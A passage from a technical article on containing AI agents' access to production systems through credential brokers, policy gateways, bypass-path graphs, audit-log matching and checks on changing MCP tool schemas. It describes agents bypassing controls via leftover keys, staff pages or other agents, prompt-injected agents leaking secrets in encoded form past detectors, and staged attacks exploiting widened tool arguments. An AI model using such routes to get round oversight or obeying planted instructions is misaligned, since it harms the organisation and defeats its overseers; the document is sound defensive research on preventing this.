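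An agent that can call the cloud directly can bypass the broker, so He and Yu also describe how to block high-risk changes made this way. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), they use Service Control Policies, rules that limit what every account in an organisation may do. These rules deny high-risk changes unless the caller is the broker or is using a session that the broker issued and labelled with the certificate's number. The agents' own roles can read information and submit proposals, but cannot change production systems.

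In Kubernetes, He and Yu give the agents and the broker separate accounts. The agents' service accounts can observe the cluster and create proposals, but only the broker's account can create, update or delete protected resources. A further check runs at admission, the stage at which Kubernetes decides whether to accept a change. It rejects any change without a certificate number and a single-use code that match the broker's records.

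Combining a broker with the organisation-wide denial gives stronger protection than a broker alone. The cloud refuses the denied changes from anyone but the broker, even someone using a powerful key that an engineer left on a laptop years ago. If PocketOS's hosting provider had enforced such a rule on deletions, the token that the agent found would not have been enough to delete the database.

In the shop, the payments API would accept refund requests only from the gateway's identity. The nightly refund script and the staff refund page would stop working when the rule took effect, unless someone had already moved them behind the gateway or given them identities with their own checks. This would be inconvenient, but the company would find out who had been issuing refunds by other routes.

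Cloud permission systems cannot express every limit. AWS, for example, may be able to restrict a session to one firewall group but not to one port. In such cases, He and Yu's design sends the call through a proxy that the broker controls, which compares the exact arguments with the certificate. A limit on the size of a refund would probably need the same treatment. If neither the platform nor the proxy can enforce a limit, the broker refuses the request.

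Anyone who steals a credential that the broker issued can still use it until it expires, to do whatever the session's own restrictions allow. These credentials last 60 seconds in Kubernetes, but AWS issues them for at least 15 minutes.

He and Yu tested the broker against nine kinds of invalid request or system fault, including altered requests, reused certificates and arguments outside the approved limits. They ran 1,000 cases of each kind, and the broker blocked every unauthorised change. They did not test an agent calling the cloud directly under another identity. The paper's proof covers that case by assuming that no agent holds a standing credential for production changes and that the cloud rejects every caller outside the broker's path. The experiments are good evidence about the broker's decisions, but whether the cloud refuses other callers depends on each company's configuration.

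The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change on AWS. Most of that time went to querying the live system and obtaining the credential. Even the longer delay would hardly matter for a refund. He and Yu consider the design suitable for risky, infrequent changes and too slow for control loops that run in microseconds.

### A boundary around requests and responses

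A broker protects the key, but the agent may still receive more data than it needs. Millstone places a trusted tool boundary between the agent and the backend, and keeps the backend credential behind it. The boundary checks the agent's requests and filters the backend's responses. When the agent looks up order 1182, for instance, the boundary could remove the customer's home address before the model sees the record.

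A connector translates each call into terms that a policy can use, such as the operation, resource, records and fields. The policy has two levels. The data owner sets limits on what any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only tighten them. If the payments team allows refunds up to $200 and the support team limits its agent to $100, the agent can refund up to $100. If the support team sets its limit to $500 instead, the agent can still refund only up to $200.

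Let *C* be the calls that the credential permits, *S* the calls that the owner's policy permits, and *A* the calls that the agent's own policy leaves available. In simplified form:

calls that can take effect through the boundary = *C* ∩ *S* ∩ *A*

If the agent can also use the credential on a direct route, *S* and *A* no longer apply, and the agent can do everything in *C*. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the credential is kept from the agent.

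Millstone states five conditions for the guarantees.

- The platform identifies the agent without relying on anything in the call, and every complete request and response passes through the boundary. Otherwise, an agent could escape its own narrower policy by claiming to be another agent.
- The policies, credential and other inputs stay fixed while the boundary evaluates a call, and the boundary denies a call that no owner rule permits.
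- Each filter has a stable meaning. If the connector cannot reliably add a restriction to a search, it must refuse the search.
- The boundary may drop a field from a change only if leaving it out is safe. In a payments API that reads a blank amount as the total of the order, dropping the amount would turn an $80 refund into a larger one.
- The boundary can trust the outside facts it uses, such as whether a chargeback is open. When a call waits for a person's approval, nothing goes to the backend, and the approval covers only the exact call that the person saw.

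The design also requires trust in the platform, the proxy, the connector, the data owner and the backend. It relies heavily on the connector, because if the connector omits an operation that the agent can call, the policy cannot refer to that operation. The company must then block the operation or govern it another way.

Millstone's evaluation used simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which manages IT requests. The main comparison covered 3,621 trials with four models. It counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer or a forbidden change took effect. The failure rate fell from 57.6 per cent with prompts alone to 0.2 per cent with the boundary. The share of tasks agents completed also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, but the share completed both safely and usefully rose by an estimated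 21.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2).

The boundary clearly reduced exposure in these tasks, but the agent also got noticeably less work done. Some information still got through indirectly. In four answers, the agent reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered its context. The evaluation excludes routes around the boundary and the production system's controls on changes, so it is better evidence for filtering customer records than for controlling refunds.

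### Advice from six national cyber agencies

Government advice is similar but less specific. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A shop that follows this advice would have to decide whether letting an agent pay out $200 without human review is low-risk.

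The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. They also describe a hypothetical support agent much like the shop's. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that received broad access at start-up. Because the agents are poorly isolated, the attacker then reaches the billing and refund agents. A broker for the support agent alone would not prevent this if the billing agent kept its own key.

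The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) also recommends layered defences and strong identity management. According to a summary in Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*, the guidance calls for central policy decision points at run time, separate domains for higher-risk agents and credentials issued only when needed. These recommendations suggest using a gateway and a broker, but they do not specify a design for either.

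### Outages, stolen secrets and tools that do not fit

A mandatory gateway becomes a single point of failure. He and Yu accept that an outage of their broker would block every change by every agent, and they recommend running copies in several data centres with a backup database. Extra copies do not remove every bottleneck. In their tests, the broker peaked at 240 AWS requests per second, after which AWS began to refuse requests for new credentials.

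Companies also need a way to make urgent changes while the broker is down. He and Yu provide for emergency accounts with their own authentication, authorisation and audit. Such an account is a direct route, so the company must keep it away from the agents. If the emergency password is in a shared document that the support agent can search, the agent could again bypass the broker.

Collecting secrets in one place also makes that place more attractive to attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate makes this point about agent systems that store API keys alongside other sensitive data, and it also applies to gateways. Kodathala concedes that an attacker who fully controls the gateway's host defeats the design. The broker that He and Yu describe issues short-lived credentials instead of permanent keys, which limits the damage from one stolen credential, but an attacker who controls the broker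 can request new ones.

The trade-off still usually favours a broker. Without one, the secrets sit on machines where a language model reads text from strangers and may follow instructions in it. A broker runs fixed code and doesn't need to interpret support tickets. A compromised broker can also do less harm if the backend keeps some checks of its own, and Muruaga says that such a layer does not replace authorisation in the backend. For example, the shop's payments API could refuse any refund above $200 from the gateway's identity, so that a thief with the gateway's key could not issue one for $8,000.

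Local tools are harder to put behind a gateway than remote ones. A support agent can do its job with a handful of remote tools, but a coding agent does most of its work on a developer's machine. Sending every file operation to a remote gateway would be slow and would give the decision point little information about what the edit does. The operating system can instead confine the agent to a project folder and a short list of network addresses. Each package source on that list is another exception to the closed network. Production credentials should be kept off the developer's machine.

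With third-party tools, the gateway can check the call to an outside server but not what the server then does with its own credentials. Filtering the response is also difficult if the server does not describe what it returns. Millstone cites a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234, or about 13 per cent, declared their output format. For the other tools, somebody must change the server or write a description and keep it up to date.

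A company also cannot install its own acceptance rules in a service that someone else runs. If an outside firm processes the shop's payments, the shop can revoke every key except the broker's, but it can use only the restrictions the firm offers. He and Yu describe moving older systems away from standing credentials as operationally complex, even on AWS and Kubernetes, which offer detailed controls. The shop could reasonably begin with refunds, where a mistake costs money, and let the agent look up delivery dates with a separate key that can only read them.

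## Checking that no route is left

A company that has closed every direct route it knows about still needs a way to look for the ones it missed. *Who Holds the Pen?* gives a property to test. The paper presents SpecHarness, software that turns an agent's instructions into requirements it can enforce. It guarantees that SpecHarness can block a forbidden action *a* in advance only if:

¬∃ *p* [ Reachable(*p*) ∧ EffectEq(*p*, *a*) ∧ BypassesAuth(*p*, *a*) ]

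The check passes if the agent can reach no path *p* that has the same effect as *a* and avoids the authorisation for *a*.

Reachable(*p*) is true if the agent can follow path *p* to its end with the tools and credentials it has. SpecHarness looks for paths through tools, their wrapper code, the interfaces for starting other programs, and the agent's file stores.

EffectEq(*p*, *a*) compares outcomes and ignores names. A refund through the shop's staff page has the same effect as a call to `issue_refund`, although the two look nothing alike in a log. The company has to decide how broadly to define the effect. Defining it as "money returned to a card" leaves out an $80 voucher. A broader definition, such as "value given to a customer", includes the voucher, so every tool that sends vouchers needs a check too.

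BypassesAuth(*p*, *a*) is true if *p* lies outside the authorisation procedure that applies to *a*, even if *p* passes some other check. The $350 refund that the support agent obtains through the billing agent is therefore a bypass, even if the request goes through the gateway.

Even many blocked attempts don't prove that no route is left, because a single untried path could still be open. Representing the routes as a graph helps, since a program can search every path in it.

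### The refund as a graph

The agent, its tools, the credentials and the backends become nodes, and an arrow joins two nodes if the first can use or reach the second. Each protected effect gets a node as well. Let *G* be the graph and *E* the set of enforcement points:

no bypass ⇔ after removing *E* from *G*, no protected effect is reachable from the agent

Graph theorists call such a set *E* a vertex cut. To run the test, a program deletes the enforcement points, starts at the agent and follows every remaining arrow. If it reaches a protected effect, the path it took is a bypass. The search visits each node at most once, so it is quick even for a large deployment.

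The shop's graph might contain four routes to a refund:

```
A  agent → issue_refund → GATEWAY → gateway's key → payments API → refund
B  agent → web tool → old key → payments API → refund
C  agent → browser → staff login → refund page → payments API → refund
D  agent → billing agent → service account → payments API → refund
```

Deleting the gateway breaks only route A. The search still reaches a refund by routes B, C and D, each of which has to be cut separately.

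| Route | Cuts that close it | A fix that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| B, the old key | Revoke the key, or block the web tool's connection to the payments API | Ending the staff session |
| C, the staff page | End the browser's staff session, or block the page from the agent's network | Revoking the old key |
| D, the billing agent | Block requests from the support agent, or remove the service account's right to refund | A closed network that still contains the billing agent |

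All three routes end at the payments API, so a rule there that accepts refunds only from the gateway's identity would block all three. The billing agent would then have to send its refunds through the gateway. Route D would now contain the gateway, so the search would find no bypass, but the support agent could still obtain its $350 refund. The graph should count the gateway as an enforcement point on route D only if the gateway applies the limit of the agent that started the request.

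Credentials are awkward to draw in an ordinary graph because a direct refund needs both a connection and a credential, but the graph treats any chain of arrows as sufficient. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes this criticism and uses a hypergraph instead, in which one arrow can start from several nodes and require all of them. The shop can still use an ordinary graph if it draws a separate node for each combination of tool and credential. For example, "old key, sent by the web tool" leads to the payments API, while "old key, read by the file tool" leads nowhere unless the file tool can open a connection.

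According to the same paper, workflow diagrams omit the power to change the system. If the support agent can edit the gateway's configuration, it can create a fifth route that a diagram of the current connections does not show, so the diagram also needs arrows for such powers.

### Stress tests on real interfaces

A graph records what people believe about a system, so someone also has to try the routes. *Who Holds the Pen?* reports 1,628 stress tests on interfaces that were candidates for advance blocking.

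| Class of test | Cases | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed proposal | 220 | 0 |
| Token scope | 220 | 0 |
| Stale token | 220 | 0 |
| Alternate path | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Subprocess | 132 | 4 |
| Total | 1,628 | 11 |

Direct access produced no violations in 220 cases. All 11 violations came from four other classes, which totalled 748 cases, and subprocesses had the highest rate, at 3 per cent. A tester who tried only direct access, bad tokens and malformed requests would have seen 880 correct results and missed every bypass.

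SpecHarness does not guarantee advance blocking on paths or interfaces where the tests found a violation. Of its 250 mandatory requirements, 110 qualified for advance blocking. For the other 140, it checks the result after the action, on channels isolated enough for this to be safe. Checking afterwards is reasonable for a file in a test workspace, but it would not suit a refund, because the money would already have been sent. The tests covered an agent that uses tools and produces files for a benchmark, so the violation rates do not apply to a payments system.

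*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists bypass checks by type of effect, including file changes, shell commands, network calls and delegation to other agents. The list is a useful starting point for a company writing its own tests. For network calls, any alternative client must be subject to the same policy and require the same temporary permission as the normal one.

Tests should attempt the action as well as query the policy. *Metis* (2026), which presents a design for checking agents' tool calls, tested one authorised and one unauthorised change on each of five routes, including a built-in write tool, a shell and a tool loaded by a plugin. All ten decisions were correct. But the test ran only the function that makes the decision, not the tools themselves, so it could not detect a tool that acts without waiting for the decision.

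A test suite should also include a known bypass. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a framework for combining security controls on agents, includes a direct alternative path for this purpose. With mediation switched off, the effect occurs even though every permit and receipt mechanism on the normal path still works. The shop could plant a working key in a test copy of its system, use it to issue a refund, and check that its tests report the refund. If they don't, finding no bypass elsewhere is only weak evidence that none exists.

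### A versioned inventory of entry points

Both the graph and the tests need a list of routes. Zhu and Wang build theirs by starting from each place where an effect becomes permanent, such as a payments ledger, and tracing back every declared way of reaching it. This is more reliable than starting from the agent's tool list, which would omit the staff page and the nightly refund script.

Each route has a record with an identifier, the interface, the entry point, the final destination and the enforcement point between entry and destination. The record also identifies the code that translates the request into a standard description of its effect, and the code that makes the last check before the change takes effect. For route C, the interface would be the browser, the entry point would be the "Refund" button and the destination would be the payments ledger.

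The inventory has a version number and a hash of its contents. When somebody adds or changes a command, endpoint, script or tool, the company must enrol the routes again under a new version. Approvals issued under the old version stop working. A new route cannot carry out a protected action until it has a record and passes through the enforcement point.

Each approval is also valid for only one route. The agent gets a ticket that names the route, the effect and the inventory version, and the system checks all three again just before the change. If the agent presents a refund-page ticket to the API, the system cancels the ticket and the agent must apply for a new one. This prevents the blank-amount problem, in which the page and the API fill in different sums.

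The graph of Zhu and Wang's 60 routes has 301 nodes, five for each route and one enforcement point that they all share. The program confirms that every entry point can reach its destination, then removes the enforcement point and confirms that none can. All 60 routes follow one template, so it is unsurprising that they all pass. As a better test, the program was given 24 deliberately faulty versions of the graph, with missing routes, altered destinations and extra arrows around the enforcement point, and it rejected them all.

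Zhu and Wang also used 1,732 scenarios of their own to estimate how much each part of the design contributes. A guard on a single interface gave the right outcome in 33.3 per cent of them, and one policy shared by all interfaces did so in 83.1 per cent. The full design gave the right outcome in every scenario, but they built the scenarios around the faults it addresses. They have not published the software or the test data, so nobody else can repeat the work yet.

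### Matching the backend's log against the decisions

The shop can also look for routes around the gateway that an agent has already used. Every refund in the payments API's log should have a matching "allow" in the gateway's log, and a refund without one may have bypassed the gateway. Zhu and Wang recommend collecting evidence from both ends of a route. A scan of the source code can miss routes that appear only when the software runs, and the backend's receipts cannot rule out an unused bypass.

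Suppose the shop compares one week of records, with these illustrative counts:

| | Count |
|---|---|
| Refunds in the payments log | 1,240 |
| Refund approvals in the gateway's log | 1,228 |
| Pairs that match on order, amount and time | 1,205 |
| Refunds with no approval | 35 |
| Approvals with no refund | 23 |

The totals differ by only 12, even though 35 refunds had no approval, because 23 approvals never led to a refund. The shop therefore has to match individual entries.

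The payments log also records which key each request used. Of the 35 unexplained refunds, 18 used the nightly script's key, 11 used the staff page's key, and 4 used the gateway's key while the gateway was restarting. The last 2 used the old key from the folder where the agent saves attachments, and these are the most likely cases of direct access by the agent. The 11 refunds that used the staff page's key need to be checked again, because the agent could have made some of them through a browser it controls.

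If the program matches a direct refund to a gateway approval, it misses the bypass. For example, the gateway might approve an $80 refund on order 1182, but the payments API times out before making it. The agent then finds the old key and issues the refund directly. The order, amount and time all agree, so the program pairs the direct refund with the unused approval. It would detect the bypass if it also compared the keys.

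Weak matching rules produce false matches by chance. Suppose the payments log had no order numbers, and the gateway approved three $80 refunds an hour at random times. If the program accepted any approval for the same amount within five minutes before or after the refund, that window would contain 0.5 approvals on average. A direct $80 refund would then have about a 39 per cent chance (1 − e<sup>−0.5</sup>) of being falsely matched to at least one approval. A narrower window reduces this risk but causes more false alarms when the two systems' clocks disagree.

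A unique decision number is a better link. The gateway would attach one to each approved request, the payments API would record it, and the matching program would accept each number only once. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that authorises agents with signed tokens, puts the decision record's identifier into the token before signing it. If a backend requires that token and records the identifier, each change can be traced to the decision that allowed it.

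Missing log entries are harder to deal with. An entry missing from the payments log hides a bypass, while one missing from the gateway's log makes a legitimate refund look suspicious. *AgentCap* notes that when logging is a separate step after enforcement, a forgotten logging call can leave a decision unrecorded. It therefore creates the decision and its record in the same branch of the code.

Some cases will stay unresolved. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an audit three possible outcomes: the action complied with the policy, it violated the policy, or the record is not sufficient to tell. The four refunds during the restart belong in the last group until the shop finds other evidence, since a thief with the gateway's key would leave the same trace. Similarly, Zhu and Wang's system reports an outcome as indeterminate if a change may have happened but no valid receipt arrives, and the agent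 must not assume that the action failed and try again.

There is little published evidence on how well such matching works. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) compared the exact contents of 63 successful web requests by a coding agent with the receipts saved by the receiving servers, and none was left over. However, they matched the agent's actions, rather than approvals, to effects, and they controlled both servers. A company with several backends, retries and unsynchronised clocks should expect messier results. In another of their experiments, the guard's decision records were missing, so an empty list of interventions could not show that the guard had never intervened.

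### Content that the rule does not read

A request can pass through the gateway and still contain data that no rule checks. Suppose `issue_refund` also accepts a note to the customer. The shop's rules check only the order and the amount, so an agent influenced by an attacker could put another customer's address in the note and the gateway would allow the call. The graph contains no bypass, because the request took the approved route.

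Singh and Srinivasa studied this problem with a coding agent that had to upload status reports to an approved service. The agent also received planted instructions to send a secret. A guard checked each request's destination, a sandbox cut off the agent's own network access, and a separate program on the host, the mediator, delivered the requests the guard approved.

In the first experiment, each configuration went through 14 attack runs and 8 harmless ones. An attack counted as harmful if the secret leaked, a request reached the forbidden service or a protected file changed.

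| Configuration | Harmful attack runs | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, with a search for lines from the secret file | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 |

The sandbox stopped both the leaks and the legitimate uploads. The mediator restored the uploads, but it delivered the secret in both runs of the attack that used the approved service. Searching each request for complete lines from the secret file stopped those leaks, but in a larger set of tasks it missed 2 of 36 attack runs. In both, the agent sent the secret value without the label that preceded it in the file. The search also failed in a separate test against Base64, a common text encoding.

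Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only a few exact messages. This blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n. A more tolerant version accepted the legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. These experiments used one model and very few tasks, and the successful rule permitted one fixed public message. They show that approving a destination can let a secret through, but not how often this would happen in practice.

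The paper also tests the guard's policy without a model or sandbox. The researchers wrote 22 actions and labelled each in advance. The policy allowed all 14 legitimate actions and blocked all 6 prohibited ones. It also allowed the other 2, which they had included as known blind spots. One sent a line from the secret file to the approved service. The other used a different address path on that service, which was allowed because the rule checked only the service's name.

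The shop could easily write this kind of test for its refund rules. But the score depends on whether the test's author thinks to include a request that is wrong in a field the rule doesn't check. Without the two blind-spot cases, the policy would have scored 20 out of 20.

Leak detectors can miss leaks. In one experiment, the detector that the researchers had specified in advance missed three encoded copies of the secret, which they found only when they decoded the saved requests afterwards. A shop that audits refund notes by searching for customers' addresses would likewise miss addresses that had been encoded.

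### Missing routes and later changes

The graph test covers only the routes in the inventory. Zhu and Wang state this limit as an explicit assumption of their proofs, which do not cover a route that both the inventory and the deployment review omit. *Who Holds the Pen?* also excludes undeclared external channels from its guarantee.

*Matoi* (2026), which examines whether the evidence behind an agent's authorisation is still valid, tested what happens when this assumption fails. The experiment used real running processes that added document revisions, granted access to documents and queued notifications. When the researchers supplied an inventory wrongly marked as complete, the check falsely reported full coverage in all 45 configurations, and nothing in its output could have revealed the error.

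*Matoi* also distinguishes between whether somebody selected a guard, whether the guard can control the change, and whether it is doing so. A diagram tends to merge these three facts. A guard in the graph may have failed to start, so the shop should send a forbidden refund through each route in a test system and confirm that the payments API never receives it.

Independent lists can reveal some routes missing from the inventory. The payments provider has a record of every active key, regardless of who created it or why. The company's login system lists who can open the refund page, and network records show which machines connect to the API. Any key, account or machine that appears in these lists but not in the inventory is a possible route.

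A complete inventory can also become outdated, for example when a developer creates a new key the next day. Re-enrolment after each change helps only if somebody reports the change, so the shop should also run the comparison on a schedule. A nightly check of the provider's active keys would catch the new key within a day, but it would not catch an employee who logs the agent's browser in to the staff page, because that creates no new key.

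## When tools change and the policy does not

A policy can become outdated when a tool changes, even if every call still goes through the gateway. The shop's permit rule lets the support agent refund up to $200 on an order that belongs to the customer in the ticket. Suppose the payments team adds an optional argument, `destination_account`, to the refund tool so that staff can refund customers whose cards have expired. The rule does not mention a destination, because refunds have always gone back to the original card. After the update, it permits refunds of up to $200 to any account.

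A policy is stale when what the gateway enforces no longer matches the systems, permissions or intentions it should reflect. One cause is a change to a tool or service. Three kinds of change can alter what a rule permits even though its text stays the same.

| Change | What stays the same | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A tool accepts new arguments | The tool's name and every old call | `issue_refund` gains a destination account |
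| The same call has a different effect | The tool's name and the arguments sent | A refund with no stated destination goes to the customer's newest card instead of the original one |
| A service behaves differently | The call, the tool's description and the version number | The payment provider changes how it converts foreign currency |

The public MCP registry reveals little about such changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. None of the 72,606 version records contained the servers' tool definitions, so a company could not learn from the registry that a tool had gained an argument. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had changed what they advertised without changing any identifier, and 4.2 per cent had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name. The 40.6 per cent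 includes reworded descriptions, many of them presumably harmless, so it does not measure how often changes were dangerous. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which studied how 515 MCP servers evolved, lists the addition of an optional parameter among the recurring patterns of change.

### New arguments and wider authority

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other field. Version 0.1.35 also accepted a `shell` field, which could be any string. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) points out that every old call still worked, so the update was backward compatible. But a policy that checks the text of a command assumes a particular interpreter. The same text can do something different in another interpreter, so the policy no longer determines what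 may run once the agent can choose the shell.

The usual versioning advice would not have flagged this update. *MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends a new major version for breaking changes to a tool schema, and a period in which the old schema still works. This protects the programs that call the tool. Adding an optional argument doesn't break any of them, so it can ship in a minor release that nobody reviews.

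Ameur and colleagues call an argument authority-bearing if its value can change the target of an action, where data goes, whose account the tool acts for, or how something runs. Search filters and page numbers do not count. Breaking old calls and widening authority are separate effects, so an update to the refund tool could have either, both or neither.

| Update to `issue_refund` | Do all old calls still work? | Does authority grow? |
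|---|---|---|
| An optional destination account | Yes | Yes |
| A required destination account | No | Yes |
| A shorter limit on the note to the customer | No | No |
| A reworded description | Yes | No |

The amount of a refund doesn't fit the definition neatly, though the shop would want to control it. SchemaCaps, the system the paper presents, avoids this problem by treating every argument as authority-bearing unless the client's own list marks it as harmless, and it never relies on the server for that classification.

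Let [*S*] be the set of calls that a schema *S* accepts. An update from *S* to *S*′ is backward compatible if:

[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′]

Let *K* be the authority-bearing arguments, together with any undeclared fields that the schema lets in, and let π<sub>K</sub>[*S*] be the combinations of values that they can take in calls that *S* accepts. The update is non-amplifying, meaning that it adds no authority, if:

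π<sub>K</sub>[*S*′] ⊆ π<sub>K</sub>[*S*]

If a call omits an argument, the argument takes the schema's default value, or ⊥ if the schema declares no default, which means that the server sets the value. The old refund schema does not declare `destination_account` and rejects undeclared fields, so the argument's only possible value is ⊥. In the new schema, it can be ⊥ or any account number. The new schema allows values that the old one did not, so the update widens the agent's authority.

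If the old schema accepted undeclared fields, as JSON Schema does by default, it already allowed a destination account with any value, even if the server ignored it. Declaring the argument then adds nothing to the set, so the update counts as harmless under the definition. The shop should therefore require schemas that reject undeclared fields before it relies on this check.

The condition compares combinations of arguments because one argument may constrain another. Suppose a schema requires either an order number or a customer number, and an update drops that requirement. Either number could be missing before the update, but now both can be missing at once.

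### When an earlier approval still applies

When a server publishes a new version of a tool, SchemaCaps decides as follows whether the user's earlier approval carries over.

1. If the server's launch command or reported name has changed, suspend the tool.
2. If the client's list now marks as harmless an argument that it used to treat as authority-bearing, suspend the tool.
3. If the server no longer labels the tool read-only, or newly labels it destructive or open to outside systems, suspend the tool.
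4. If the schema is identical, keep the approval, even if the description has changed.
5. If the schema ties arguments together in a way that prevents separate checks, or refers to a definition that the checker cannot find, suspend the tool.
6. Go through every argument that the list does not mark as harmless. Suspend the tool if the old schema would have rejected the argument, if the argument has become optional, accepts null for the first time or has a different default, or if an argument that was required or had a default has disappeared. Also suspend it if the schema has started to accept undeclared fields.
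7. Compare the values that each argument accepts before and after. Suspend the tool unless the checker confirms that the old schema allowed all of them.
8. Otherwise, attach the approval to the new schema and save a signed record.

The client hides a suspended tool from the model and refuses calls to it. The user can then approve the new version, tighten the policy or refuse the update. A server cannot evade the rule by first changing a tool's schema to allow undeclared fields and later declaring a dangerous one, because the first change already suspends the tool.

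Each automatic step can only keep or narrow the authority, so no series of steps can widen it. Ameur and colleagues verified this reasoning with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof assumes the verdict at each step is correct, which is less certain. In a synthetic test, the version that conference reviewers saw silently accepted 27 of 330 widening changes because it did not handle two cases. The corrected version accepted none of the 330, and none of 333 in a second set from the same generator.

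### The pilot on 39 servers

The researchers then applied the rule to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed between successive releases. In 580 of these cases, the change was compatible with every old call, and 412 of those 580 widened some part of the schema.

Far fewer changes touched an argument that carries authority. A program that searched for argument names suggesting authority flagged 84 of the compatible changes. Two of the researchers then labelled 176 cases without seeing the program's results, and a third settled their disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 that the program had missed, for a total of at least 76. One of the missed arguments was `saveScript`, so filtering by name is a poor substitute for knowing what an argument does.

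The 84 flagged changes came from only six servers. Two of them produced 62 of the changes, in one case by adding two file-path arguments to 37 tools. The official reference servers had no flagged changes. The sample also favoured popular packages that run on the user's own machine. The pilot therefore shows that compatible updates do widen authority in real software, but a company can't use it to predict how often updates to its own tools will do so.

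The more useful result for a company is the number of approvals that each rule would request.

| Rule | Requests for re-approval | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition, including the description | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps, with every argument treated as authority-bearing | 645 | 0 |
| Ask only if old calls would break | 617 | 412 |

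Pinning means approving one exact version of a tool and requiring new approval after any change. The compatibility rule triggers the fewest approval requests of the four, but many are for updates that only narrow what a tool accepts, and it lets through all 412 compatible updates that widen it. SchemaCaps stops those 412 with only 28 more requests than the compatibility rule.

SchemaCaps makes fewer approval requests than pinning partly because it ignores narrower schemas and reworded descriptions. But a server can change its behaviour in the same release as one of these edits, and pinning would at least prompt somebody to look. The pilot did not measure how many of the 645 requests users would consider pointless. Ameur and colleagues accept that 645 is still enough to tempt people to approve requests without reading them.

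### What current clients do

Most clients don't check for widened schemas. In September 2026, the same researchers surveyed three software kits for building MCP clients, four applications and one security scanner. In the middle of a session, their test server changed a file-reading tool so that it was no longer restricted to one folder and could send data to an added web address.

| Product | Evidence | Response to a wider schema |
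|---|---|---|
| MCP TypeScript SDK | Test and source code | Sends the wider call without comparing schemas |
| MCP Python SDK | Test and source code | Sends the wider call |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test and source code | Silent by default, with an optional check that reports any change |
| mcp-scan | Test and source code | No warning, because the tested version compares only descriptions |
| VS Code | Source code | Keeps the approval, which depends on the tool's name |
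| Claude Code | Documentation | Refreshes the tool list, with permission rules that match tool names |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Unknown |
| Cursor | Documentation | Unknown |

None of the six products with known behaviour asked for approval again when a tool changed. A company that approves a tool in one of these products has in effect approved any arguments that later versions of the tool accept, unless the company's own gateway adds a check.

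The researchers also staged attacks in which a planted instruction told the agent to use the new freedom, for example to send a report to an outside address. SchemaCaps blocked every attack that depended on a visible change to the schema, while the compatibility rule allowed them all. In place of a model, the researchers used a script that always obeyed the instruction. This is a fair test of the block, because the client's decision does not depend on who proposes the call, but it does not measure how often a real model would obey. None of the rules stopped an attack in which the server changed its behaviour without changing its schema.

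### The same call with a different effect

GitHub's MCP server has a tool that creates code repositories and takes an optional argument, `private`. In version 1.3.0, a call that omits the argument creates a public repository, but in version 1.4.0 the same call creates a private one. GitHub changed the default because automated workflows could otherwise expose source code by accident (SamMorrowDrums, 2026, *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted*).

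A tool call can be dangerous when it runs under a different version of the tool from the one whose description the agent read. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) describes an agent that needs to create a private repository. It reads the description for version 1.4.0, in which repositories are private by default, and correctly omits the `private` argument. If the operators then roll back to version 1.3.0, or a load balancer sends the call to a server still running it, the call creates a public repository. The call is valid under both versions, so a policy that inspects its arguments does not detect the problem.

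In a similar case, one test release of Microsoft's MCP server for Azure added an option for public network access and turned it off by default. The previous release turned public access on for the same call. In 30 paired tests, calls that would have left public access off on the newer release requested public access when they reached the older one. The researchers recorded the requests locally and created no cloud resources.

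Ordinary maintenance can cause the mismatch. Kim and Kang put two old and two new copies of the GitHub server behind a load balancer that chose between them at random. Whenever an agent wrote a call from the new description and the balancer sent it to an old copy, the call requested a public repository. In another test, a hosted model called an invented tool whose default recipient was safe. An update changed the default while each call waited for permission, and all 12 calls went to the wrong recipient. The same problem could affect a refund that is waiting for a supervisor's approval.

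Comparing descriptions would catch some of these changes but not all. Two releases of a reference server for Git had the same relevant description, but the older one treated an argument as a command-line option and wrote a file, while the newer one rejected it. In the database server DBHub, version 0.22.2 changed data while in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejected the same call. The newer release was safer in both pairs, so a company that rolls back to an old version may bring back a security flaw.

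### Tying a call to the version that shaped it

Kim and Kang propose formation-consistent dispatch as a remedy. When the agent forms a call, trusted software outside the model records the description the model saw and the exact program and configuration behind it. The record may also include one successor, added at the same time. The gateway runs the call only on the original implementation or, if that has been fully retired by then, on the successor. Later decisions can remove an implementation from the record but cannot add one. If neither is available, the call stops, and the agent must form a new one and obtain any approval again.

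The successor must also do what the user approved. For a particular call, the system requires:

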